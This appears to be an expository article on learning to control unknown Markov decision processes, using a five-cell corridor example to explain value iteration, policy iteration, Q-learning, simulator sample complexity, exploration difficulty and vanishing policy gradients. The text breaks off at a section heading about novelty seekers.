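# Learning to control an unknown Markov decision process: exploration, divergence and regularisation

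## Markov decision processes and what a learner may know about them

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions. Each action brings an immediate reward and changes, partly by chance, the situation the agent faces next. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. Ecologists, economists and health researchers use it, and it is the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring.

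Anyone who has the full description of an MDP can compute the best way to act without trying any actions. A program without that description has to act to find out what its actions do, and in doing so it may get stuck where it learns nothing, enter a state it cannot leave, or corrupt its own estimates. Regularisation, which adds a penalty or constraint to the learning problem, is sometimes regarded as the remedy, but it is hard to judge whether it works without exact definitions of the problem and of each failure.

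### The parts of an MDP

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build an MDP from five parts:

- a set of states, where a state is the agent's present situation (the position of a self-driving car, say, or the condition of a patient);
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
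- a reward function $r(s,a)$, the immediate payment for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks later rewards.

The transition probabilities and the reward function make up the model. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this condition loses no generality in principle, because the state can always be defined to include the past. Doing so makes the set of states much larger. An MDP also assumes that the agent observes the full state. If the agent observes only part of it, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, which is far harder to solve.

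Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. This keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite and favours policies that reach their reward sooner. Murphy notes that discounting by $\gamma$ amounts to assuming that the interaction ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still matter. It is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

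A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed, so the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The average of a state's Q-values, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, is the value of the state. Q-values are useful for comparing actions in the same state.

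In a finite MDP at least one policy is the best in every state at once, and it needs no randomness. This is a helpful fact, because it means that the agent never has to trade a good outcome from one state against a good outcome from another. An asterisk marks the values of such an optimal policy. Its Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

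$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')$$

Under the Bellman optimality equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The optimal Q-values are the only values that satisfy this equation for all states and actions together. Recomputing a value from the right-hand side is called a Bellman backup. An agent that has the optimal Q-values can act optimally without a model by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. But the right-hand side contains $r$ and $P$, so an agent without the model cannot compute the backup directly.

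### The corridor

A very small MDP is enough to show most of what can go wrong. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altun, 2010) tested learning methods on a five-state chain called the Single Chain Problem, after an earlier version by Furmston and Barber. The corridor is that chain with plainer names. It is deterministic, with five cells in a row and two actions.

| Cell | Advance leads to | Advance pays | Return leads to | Return pays |
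|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The corridor has a discount factor of 0.9, whereas Peters and colleagues scored policies in the original problem by their average reward per step. Their drawing attaches the reward of 10 to the returning action, but their text attaches it to advancing, and the corridor follows the text.

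The Bellman equation turns this table into a handful of sums. Write $V^{*}(s)$ for the larger of the two optimal Q-values in cell $s$. Then

$$Q^{*}(s,\text{Return}) = 2 + 0.9\,V^{*}(1) \quad \text{for every cell } s$$

$$Q^{*}(s,\text{Advance}) = 0.9\,V^{*}(s+1) \quad \text{for cells 1 to 4}$$

$$Q^{*}(5,\text{Advance}) = 10 + 0.9\,V^{*}(5)$$

Return has the same value in every cell because it always gives a reward of 2 and leads to cell 1. The problem is therefore to find the value of advancing, which isn't obvious from cell 1. An agent that keeps advancing from there receives nothing for four steps and 10 on the fifth, which discounting reduces to $0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.56$. Choosing Return for all five steps gives a discounted total of 8.19. Advancing therefore gives less over the first five steps, and whether it is better in the long run depends on what the agent can collect in cell 5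 afterwards.

With the table, this can be solved by arithmetic. An agent that starts in cell 1 without the table must Advance five times in a row before it first receives the reward of 10, and each of the first four Advances looks worse than the Return it replaced. *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar problem, the "keylock" MDP, in which one action advances along a chain and the other leads back to the start, but the only reward is at the far end. The corridor is harder in one respect, because turning back is also rewarded.

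The corridor is milder in another respect because the agent can return from every cell. It therefore has no trap, meaning a set of low-reward states that the agent can never leave.

### Four kinds of access

The definition of an MDP does not specify how a learner gets information about its transition probabilities and rewards. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, made this a separate assumption and showed how much the sample complexity of learning depends on it.

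The strongest assumption is that the learner knows the model. In Kakade's terms, such a learner has only computational ignorance about the world, since it has all the facts it needs but may still have a lot to compute. Kakade gives chess, Go, backgammon and Tetris as examples of environments with simple, fully known rules. Computing a good policy from a known model is called planning. In large problems, the model is too large to write out as a table, so planners often draw random samples from a compact description of it. These samples save computation but give the planner no new information.

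A learner with simulator access can name any state and action and receive a random next state, but it doesn't see the probabilities. The literature also calls this a generative model, a term that now has another meaning. Kakade considers simulator access a much stronger assumption than learning by acting and a much weaker one than complete knowledge. In the corridor, a learner with a simulator, unlike one that learns by acting, can try Advance in cell 5 on its first query. If it knows that outcomes there never vary, it can learn everything about the corridor from ten queries, one for each pair of cell and action.

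Chen and colleagues conclude that a simulator in effect removes the need for exploration. That seems right for the MDPs they study, which are small enough to tabulate, but it does not carry over to very large ones. No learner can query every state of such an MDP, and a simulator is of limited help to a learner that doesn't know which states to query. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that must pick a good policy from a given class. They prove that even with full simulator access and a strong assumption about the class, such learners can need more samples than the difficulty of exploring the MDP itself would account for.

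With direct interaction, the learner sees only the transitions that follow from its own actions in its current state. Usually an episode ends after some number of steps and the learner goes back to a starting state, whatever it has done, without having to take any actions to get there. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) gives the usual interval between these resets as a few hundred or a few thousand steps. If the interval is too short, the learner may never see some transitions. For example, if episodes in the corridor begin in cell 1 and last four steps, no policy will ever sample the 10.

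Resets are an assumption, though they are so common in experiments that this is easy to forget. In software they take no effort. In robotics, according to *Leave no Trace* (2017), a reset means running a hard-coded routine or having a person put the robot back by hand. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an "oracle reset" that hides the difficulties an agent faces on its own.

The hardest case is direct interaction without resets, in which the learner must follow what Kakade calls "one unbroken chain of experience". *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* uses the term reset-free more loosely, for anything from one reset every few hundred thousand steps to a single reset at the start. A learner that seldom revisits its starting state gets little direct evidence of how well its policy does from there. A more serious problem is that it can't rely on a reset to undo its mistakes.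 This matters little in the corridor, where the learner can go back to the start at any time by choosing Return, and is rewarded for doing so. If the corridor had a trap, the same learner might be unable to recover from a single mistake.

These four assumptions can be ordered from strongest to weakest. A learner with a model can simulate the process by sampling from the known probabilities. A learner with a simulator can generate episodes by chaining queries together from a starting state, and a learner with resets can always decline to use them. A learner with weaker access can only estimate what stronger access would provide. Kakade gives the example of helicopter control, where researchers fitted a model to flight data and then planned with that model. This worked partly because an expert pilot had flown the helicopter by remote control and so collected data in conditions that would otherwise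 have been out of reach.

There are also intermediate forms of access. A local simulator lets the learner return to any state it has already visited and continue from there. According to *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023), this is easy to arrange in most simulators by saving the simulator's state. A reset distribution starts the learner in states chosen to cover the MDP well. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that when the policy class may not contain an optimal policy, neither a local simulator nor a well-chosen reset distribution alone is enough to find the best policy in the class with a reasonable number of samples. The two together are enough, at least in MDPs where a few hidden states generate all the observations and the reset distribution meets a coverage condition.

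Offline learning doesn't fit neatly on the ladder. The learner receives a fixed set of past transitions and can't act, so it can't fill the gaps in its data.

### What "unknown reward" means

An agent that doesn't know the model usually doesn't know the reward function either, but that function is fixed, and the agent receives a sample from it each time it takes an action. Murphy writes the reward as a random signal whose distribution depends on the state, the action and the next state. The function $r(s,a)$ is the average of that signal.

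Such an average is fairly easy to learn. Chen and colleagues assume a known reward throughout to simplify the presentation, and remark that the assumption can often be relaxed. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the same assumption on the ground that unknown rewards are comparatively easy to handle. Suppose that Advance in cell 5 paid 0 or 20 on the toss of a coin. After 100 tries, the sample average would typically be within about 1 of the true average of 10. The hard part is reaching cell 5 a hundred times. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a set of lecture notes, separates the two difficulties using bandit problems, in which the environment resets after every action. A bandit learner only has to deal with the unknown reward, because its actions never change its state.

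Better exploration cannot correct a wrongly specified reward. Suppose the designer of the corridor wanted the agent to stand guard in cell 3 but wrote the table above by mistake. Every sample the agent draws comes from that table, so more data only brings its estimates closer to the mistaken values. This problem is separate from the failures of learning in an unknown MDP, which arise even when the reward function is exactly what its designer intended.

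### Three meanings of "divergence"

The word "divergence" turns up in this literature for two failures and one measuring device.

Value divergence means that value estimates grow without bound during learning. True values are bounded. No reward in the corridor exceeds 10, so no policy there can be worth more than $10/(1-0.9) = 100$ from any cell, and an estimate that climbs past 100 must be wrong. An estimate that settles at 60 when the true value is 40 is also wrong, but it has not diverged. Estimates can diverge even when the policy is fixed.

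Policy drift is the movement of a policy to states and actions that its data do not cover. Suppose a learner has data only from cells 1 to 3, so its estimates for cell 4 are guesses. If one of those guesses is high, the updated policy will lead the learner there without evidence. Peters and colleagues regard methods that step far from their data as problematic for this kind of reason. They also describe the reverse error, in which an update steers the policy away from states where the learner has so far tried only bad actions. Both errors can occur even when all the estimates are finite and moderate.

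The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a number that measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is zero when the two distributions agree, and infinite when $p$ gives positive probability to an outcome that $q$ rules out. It isn't symmetric. If a new policy chooses Advance with probability 0.9 where the old one chose it with probability 0.5, the divergence of the new from the old is 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and that of the old from the new is 0.51. A learner that starts from a bad policy should end up far from it, so a large KL divergence is not in itself a fault. Peters and colleagues use the KL divergence to limit how far each update may move the distribution of states and actions from the observed data, and they warn that too generous a limit can destroy the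 policy.

The effect of a limit on KL divergence depends on which distributions are compared. Suppose the change from 0.5 to 0.9 happens in every cell of the corridor. The divergence between the old and new action probabilities is still 0.37 in each cell, but the chance of walking from cell 1 to cell 5 without turning back rises from 6 per cent to 66 per cent, so the new policy will spend much of its time where the old one seldom went. The limit that Peters and colleagues impose accounts for this shift because it covers states and actions jointly, whereas a limit on the action probabilities in each cell would not.

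## Value iteration and policy iteration, and what is lost without a model

An agent that has the corridor's table can work out the best policy before it takes a step. The two standard ways to do this are value iteration, which Richard Bellman published in 1957, and policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960.

### Value iteration

Value iteration applies the Bellman backup to every state, over and over:

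1. Give every state a starting value, usually zero.
2. For each state and action, add the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next state, using the current values.
3. Replace each state's value with the largest of these sums.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values hardly change, then pick the action with the largest sum in each state.

One pass through steps 2 and 3 is a sweep. Starting from zero, the corridor's values develop like this:

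| Sweep | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Better action in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Return |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 9 | 19 | Return |
| 3 | 5.42 | 5.42 | 8.1 | 17.1 | 27.1 | Return |
| 4 | 6.88 | 7.29 | 15.39 | 24.39 | 34.39 | Return |
| 5 | 8.19 | 13.85 | 21.95 | 30.95 | 40.95 | Return |
| 6 | 12.47 | 19.76 | 27.86 | 36.86 | 46.86 | Advance |
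| Limit | 65.61 | 72.9 | 81 | 90 | 100 | Advance |

Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995), describe the sweeps as solutions to longer and longer problems. The first sweep gives the best total for an agent with one step left, the second with two, and so on. This is why Advance has the higher value in cell 1 only at the sixth sweep. An agent with five steps can collect the 10 once, which is worth less than five Returns, but an agent with six steps can collect it twice.

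The values converge because each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the discount factor:

$$\max_s |V_{k+1}(s) - V^{*}(s)| \;\le\; \gamma \,\max_s |V_k(s) - V^{*}(s)|$$

Suppose no value in the current table is off by more than 10. The backup uses the exact rewards, so they add no error. An average of next-state values is off by at most 10, and a discount factor of 0.9 reduces this to 9. Choosing the largest sum can't increase the error, because if every sum is within 9 of its true value, the largest sum is within 9 of the largest true value.

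In the corridor the largest starting error is 100, so the error after $k$ sweeps is at most $100 \times 0.9^k$. From the sixth sweep on, every cell's value is too low by exactly this amount. The error after six sweeps is still about 53, but the policy is already optimal, because equal errors in all the cells cancel when the planner compares two actions.

The planner has no way to detect that its policy is optimal, though. Littman and colleagues give a stopping rule that bounds the error instead. Once the largest change in value in a sweep falls below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, the resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in every state. For $\varepsilon = 1$ in the corridor, this happens at sweep 51, which is 45 sweeps after the policy became optimal.

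### Policy iteration

Policy iteration keeps a complete policy and improves it:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Compute its exact value in every state by solving one linear equation per state.
3. In each state, switch to the action with the highest Q-value under the current policy, or keep the current action if nothing beats it.
4. Stop if no action changed. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Each new policy is at least as good as the last in every state and strictly better in at least one. There are finitely many policies (32 in the corridor), so the process has to end, and it ends at an optimal policy.

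Suppose the planner starts with the policy that always chooses Return, which is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ in every cell. Advancing once and then returning forever is worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$ from cells 1 to 4, so the planner changes nothing there. In cell 5, advancing once is worth $10 + 18 = 28$, so the planner switches to Advance. The value of cell 5 then rises to 100, which makes Advance worth 90 in cell 4, and the planner switches there in the next round. It switches one cell further back each round and reaches cell 1 in round five. Round six changes nothing, and the planner stops with the exact values 65.61, 72.9, 81, 90 and 100 for cells 1 to 5.

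*Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, 2018) gives a short proof of the known result that each round of policy iteration, like each sweep of value iteration, multiplies the error by at most the discount factor. In the corridor, the largest shortfall from the optimal values goes 80, 70, 61, 52.9, 45.61 and then 0. Policy iteration therefore needs no more rounds than value iteration needs sweeps, but each round takes more computation. With $S$ states and $A$ actions per state, a sweep takes on the order of $S^2A$ arithmetic operations, and a round of policy iteration takes about $S^3$ more to solve the linear equations.

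Both methods went through bad policies before converging. Policy iteration started with one that was wrong in all five cells, and value iteration had the wrong action in cell 1 for five sweeps. These errors lost no reward, because the planner never acted in the corridor. A trap would have been just as harmless, since the planner would only have computed a low value for it.

### How expensive planning can get

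Planning takes computation, and the results on how much it takes depend heavily on the discount factor and on whether the planner needs the exact optimum.

Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that, for a fixed discount factor, policy iteration is strongly polynomial. This means that a polynomial in the number of states and actions bounds the number of arithmetic operations, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have. For the corridor his bound comes to 1,385 rounds. Scherrer's tighter bound, for an MDP with $m$ state-action pairs, is

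$$(m - S)\left\lceil \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \right\rceil$$

which comes to 120 rounds, against the six that the corridor takes.

Value iteration has no such guarantee for the exact optimum. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) shows this with three states. In the first state, the agent can either take one of several immediate rewards and get nothing afterwards, or move to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Moving is worth slightly more than the largest immediate reward. Value iteration adds only one more step of the future rewards in each sweep, so the immediate reward looks better until their sum has nearly reached its limit. Each added action can bring the largest immediate reward closer to the value of moving, so the number of sweeps can grow arbitrarily fast with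 the number of actions.

Feinberg and Huang's example doesn't matter to a planner that will accept a policy within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best. With a discount factor of 0.9, value iteration can take about 950 sweeps to find the better action in their example, but that action is then better by less than $10^{-42}$. Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, prove that value iteration is strongly polynomial if the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the tolerated error are all fixed.

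Ye's result left open what happens when the discount factor is not fixed. Researchers already knew that Howard's policy iteration, the version above that updates all states at once, can take exponentially many rounds on MDPs with random transitions. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) construct a family of deterministic discounted MDPs with at most two actions per state on which the number of rounds also grows exponentially with the number of states. The policies act as a binary counter, representing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and policy iteration has to go through them all.

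The conditions matter here. The result holds from a particular starting policy, and the discount factor approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of states $N$ grows:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{1}{4^{N} r_{\max}}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size, before a shift that makes all the rewards non-negative. By their formula for the number of states, a 20-bit counter, which forces over a million rounds, takes 2,369 states. Its effective horizon is at least $4^{2369}$ steps. So there is no conflict with Ye's theorem of 2011, whose bound grows with the effective horizon. There is also an easy way out for deterministic MDPs. Dantzig's rule changes only the single action with the largest gain in each round, and it is strongly polynomial on them whatever the discount factor.

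The number of states is a more practical limit. Littman and colleagues point out that "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of an MDP written out state by state, so the guarantee is of little use for a game like chess, which has too many positions to list.

### Without the model, but with a simulator

Now take away the table but let the learner query any state and action. The obvious method is to draw $n$ samples for each pair, use the observed frequencies as if they were the true transition probabilities, and plan on the resulting estimated MDP. This works about as well as any method can. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total number of samples that it needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal is about

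$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a thousand times as many.

The third power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes some work to prove. Sampling error in the transition probabilities is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. It multiplies values of size up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ and builds up over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so a simple argument bounds the error by $1/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{n})$ and gives a fourth power in the sample count. But the errors can't be at their worst at every step, because the discounted variances along a path add up to the variance of the total discounted reward, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. This removes one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the sample count.

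*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) proved the rate for estimating the optimal Q-values, but accurate Q-values don't directly give an equally accurate policy. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proved the rate for policies at every level of accuracy, up to logarithmic factors. A learner can therefore find a useful policy from fewer samples than the model has entries, so it doesn't need an accurate model to plan well.

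Li and colleagues had to add small random perturbations to the rewards or else plan conservatively. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, get the rate with plain planning on the estimated MDP and with a sharper logarithm, so only the earlier proof needed those additions. They also prove that no learner that fixes the number of samples per pair in advance can do better by more than a constant factor. They give their own lower bound partly because they found gaps in one that Azar and colleagues published in 2013. For learners that choose each query after seeing earlier answers, they cite a 2020 lower bound by Feng and colleagues that differs only in the logarithm.

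These are worst-case figures. For the corridor, with rewards divided by 10 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the formula gives a million samples. But the corridor is deterministic, so ten samples, one per state-action pair, are enough to make the estimated MDP exact.

A simulator removes the need for exploration in MDPs of this size. It also removes the danger of exploring, because the learner can sample a transition into a trap without ending up there.

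### Q-learning as a sampled backup

With direct interaction, the learner gets one transition at a time, from wherever it happens to be. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns each transition into a small piece of value iteration. Without the model, the learner can't average over next states as the Bellman backup requires. But whenever it takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment draws a next state $s'$ from exactly the right distribution. If the learner works out the backup for that one next state, using its current estimates, it gets an unbiased sample of the full average. A single sample is noisy, so the learner moves its estimate only part of the way, by a step size $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

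$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the target. It contains other estimates, so Q-learning bootstraps. It also uses the best next action according to the table, even if the learner takes a different one. This makes Q-learning off-policy, which means the learner can gather data with one policy and learn the values of another.

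In the corridor, the learner starts from a table of zeros with a step size of one half. The first Advance in cell 5 has a target of 10 and moves the estimate to 5. The second has a target of $10 + 0.9 \times 5 = 14.5$ and moves it to 9.75. The estimate for advancing in cell 4 is still zero, because the learner hasn't gone from 4 to 5 since it found the reward. If it keeps walking the whole corridor and returning, the effect of the 10 moves back one cell per trip and reaches cell 1 on the fifth trip. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, apply a known remedy to a related problem, maximising the chance of reaching a target. They store a whole episode and apply the updates in reverse order, which can carry the effect from the target to the start in one pass.

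Q-learning also needs less memory than a full model, because its table has $SA$ entries, while a table of transition probabilities has $S^2A$. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, Q-learning stores 10,000 numbers and the full model stores 10 million.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Watkins and Peter Dayan published a full proof in 1992 that the table converges to $Q^{*}$ with probability one in any finite discounted MDP with bounded rewards, under a condition on the step sizes. If $\alpha_n$ is the step size at the $n$th try of a pair, then for every pair

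$$\sum_{n} \alpha_n = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n} \alpha_n^2 < \infty$$

The first condition makes the steps large enough in total to undo any bad starting estimate, and the second makes them shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. The choice $\alpha_n = 1/n$ satisfies both.

*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) shows how close Q-learning is to planning. Regehr and Ayoub build an artificial MDP from the learner's record. Taking an action in this MDP means drawing one of the learner's past tries of that action in that state, with probabilities set by the step sizes. The process then moves to the state that followed that try and continues with only the earlier part of the record. The optimal Q-values of the artificial MDP always equal the entries of the Q-learning table. As the record grows, the artificial MDP approaches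 the real one, so its optimal Q-values approach $Q^{*}$.

Since no step size exceeds 1, the first sum can be infinite only if the learner tries the pair infinitely often. The condition therefore requires infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, as Regehr and Ayoub remark, and this is a large assumption. The condition does not specify how the learner should achieve it. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that in Q-learning "there is no guidance on how to choose the next action", and *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) notes that the visits may come about in any way.

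So the theorem assumes that the exploration problem is already solved. Suppose a learner in the corridor starts in cell 1 with a table of zeros and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If it tries Return first, that estimate rises above zero while the estimate for Advance stays at zero, so it never tries Advance. Its estimate for Return settles at 20, which is the correct value of returning forever. The learner gets 20 when it could have had 65.61, even though nothing has diverged. Adding a small chance of a random action at every step satisfies the condition here, because the learner will then try every action in every cell infinitely often. The theorem gives no limit on how long learning takes.

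The condition can also be impossible or dangerous to meet. Suppose cell 3 has a third action, Jump, which drops the agent into a pit that pays nothing and has no exit. Without resets, the learner can try Jump only once and then never sees the rest of the corridor again. No way of choosing actions can meet the condition, so the theorem doesn't apply. With resets, the condition can hold, but only if the learner jumps into the pit infinitely often, which is acceptable in a video game but not for a helicopter. Chang and Bansal avoid the first difficulty by assuming that their MDPs have no region where the agent could stay forever without reaching a terminal state, and that every episode restarts from the same place. They note that a standard construction collapses each such region into a single state, but this requires knowing which states belong to the region.

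The theorem assumes no regularisation. The update doesn't penalise large estimates or policies that lack randomness, and it doesn't keep the policy near an earlier one. The estimates still stay bounded, even if the learner explores badly. If every entry in the corridor's table starts between 0 and 100, no target can exceed $10 + 0.9 \times 100 = 100$, and a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 100 stays in that range.

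Regularisation can even do harm here. Suppose each update also subtracts $\alpha\lambda Q(s,a)$, a penalty that pulls every estimate towards zero. The learner still converges, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ its estimate for advancing in cell 5 settles at 50, when the true value is 100. With $\lambda = 0.35$, Return has the higher estimate in cell 1, so the learner ends up with the wrong policy. The penalty acts like a lower discount factor, which makes a reward five steps away count for too little.

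All of this relies on a separate table entry for every state-action pair. If a learner instead estimates Q-values using a formula with shared parameters, updating one estimate also changes others, and the estimates can grow without bound.

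## Uninformative states and why random trial and error stays in them

In the corridor, a learner with even a small chance of acting at random will eventually try every action in every state, which is all the exploration that the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires. But this can take a very long time if the learner spends most of its steps in states where it has nothing left to learn.

### What makes a state uninformative

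A state is uninformative if further experience there would hardly change what the learner does. One way to measure this is to ask how much one more try of an action would change the learner's estimate of the model, on average. Loxley (2025), in *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration*, uses a measure of this kind, the predicted information gain:

$$h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\; \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\hat{P}_{+s'}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)$$

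Here $\hat{P}$ is the learner's current estimate of the transition probabilities, and $\hat{P}_{+s'}$ is the estimate it would have after one more transition to $s'$. Loxley computes the estimate by counting past transitions and adding 0.05 to every count, so that unseen transitions still have a small probability.

Before the learner first tries Return in cell 1, all five cells seem equally likely to come next, and the predicted gain is 0.95 (with natural logarithms). The gain falls to 0.15 after one try, 0.004 after ten and 0.00004 after a hundred. The reward is 2 every time, so cell 1 soon becomes uninformative even though it is rewarding. An untried Advance in cell 2 also has a predicted gain of 0.95, but its reward is 0, so cell 2 is informative without being rewarding. The gain also depends on the learner's record, so a state that is uninformative to one learner may be informative to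 another.

Information gain is only a proxy for progress towards the best policy, because it includes knowledge that doesn't help find that policy. For example, if a biased coin toss decided which of two equivalent cells an action led to, learning the bias would count as information gain but would never change the best policy.

### How long random exploration takes

To collect the 10 from cell 1, a learner has to choose Advance five times in a row. Suppose it advances with probability $p$ at every step, and let $E_n$ be the average number of steps until it has advanced $n$ times in a row. It first needs $n-1$ Advances in a row, which takes $E_{n-1}$ steps, and then one more step. With probability $1-p$ that step is a Return and everything starts again. So $E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + (1-p)E_n$, which gives

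$$E_n = \frac{E_{n-1}+1}{p} = \frac{p^{-n}-1}{1-p}$$

With $p = 1/2$, the average waits for one to five Advances are 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, so each extra cell roughly doubles the wait.

A learner that already prefers Return waits far longer. If it prefers Return in every cell and acts at random 10 per cent of the time, half of its random actions are Advances, so $p$ is only 0.05.

| Behaviour | Average steps to the first 10, 5 cells | 20 cells |
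|---|---|---|
| Random at every step | 62 | 2.1 million |
| Prefers Return, random 10% of the time | 3.4 million | about $10^{26}$ |
| Prefers Return, random 1% of the time | 320 billion | about $10^{46}$ |

If the learner's data come only from cells 1 to 4, it has good reason to prefer Return, which is the best action for everything it has seen. Once it learns to choose Return, it collects little of the data that could correct this preference. Even the first reward of 10 doesn't change the preference. If the step size is one half, the estimate for Advance in cell 5 is zero, and the estimates for Return have settled at 20, the target is $10 + 0.9 \times 20 = 28$ and the estimate for Advance rises only to 14, which is still below 20.

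The problem comes from acting on the estimates too early. Q-learning is off-policy, so the learner could keep choosing actions at random while it updates its table. It would then collect the reward of 10 once every 32 steps on average, which would give it plenty of data. But random behaviour earns only about 1.3 per step in the long run, while always returning earns 2 and staying in cell 5 earns 10.

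### Policy gradients that vanish

Some methods adjust the policy directly. They write it as a formula with parameters and keep changing the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, which is called the policy gradient. One might hope that this direction would point towards a distant reward even when the learner seldom gets there. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, show why it may be too small to follow. If the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, the gradient is

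$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi}}{\partial \pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d^{\pi}(s)\; Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the discounted share of its time that the policy spends in state $s$. A state that the policy seldom visits gets little weight, however good its actions are. In the corridor, a learner that starts in cell 1 and advances with probability $p$ spends a share $(0.9p)^4$ of its discounted time in cell 5. This is 4 per cent for $p = 0.5$ and 0.0004 per cent for $p = 0.05$.

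Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions and a discount factor of $H/(H+1)$. The only reward is a 1 at the far end. Suppose every action has some probability, but the one that leads towards the reward has a probability below one quarter in every state. Then the size of the gradient is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{H/4}$$

although the policy falls short of the optimal value by roughly $H/8$ or more. The same bound covers many higher derivatives, so methods that use curvature to escape from flat regions don't help. The conditions are stricter than they look, because they cover the gradient itself only when $H$ is at least about 560. By then the bound is below $10^{-66}$, far too small for any practical step size.

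These figures are for exact gradients. A learner that estimates the gradient from samples does worse, because it will almost certainly never reach the reward, so its estimate will be zero. The corridor has a different problem, since Return has a reward too. Under a policy that chooses at random in every cell, Return in cell 1 is worth 12.85 and Advance is worth 11.26, so the gradient there initially favours the wrong action instead of vanishing.

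Algorithms that explore deliberately can still learn the chain from a polynomial number of samples, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. The start states also matter. They prove that gradient ascent converges to an optimal policy if it uses exact gradients, a small enough step size and the common softmax policy (which turns unrestricted numbers into probabilities), and if every state has some chance of being the start. They leave open whether it does so without this last condition, and they conjecture that even with it, convergence can be exponentially slow.

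### Novelty seekers and the noisy TV

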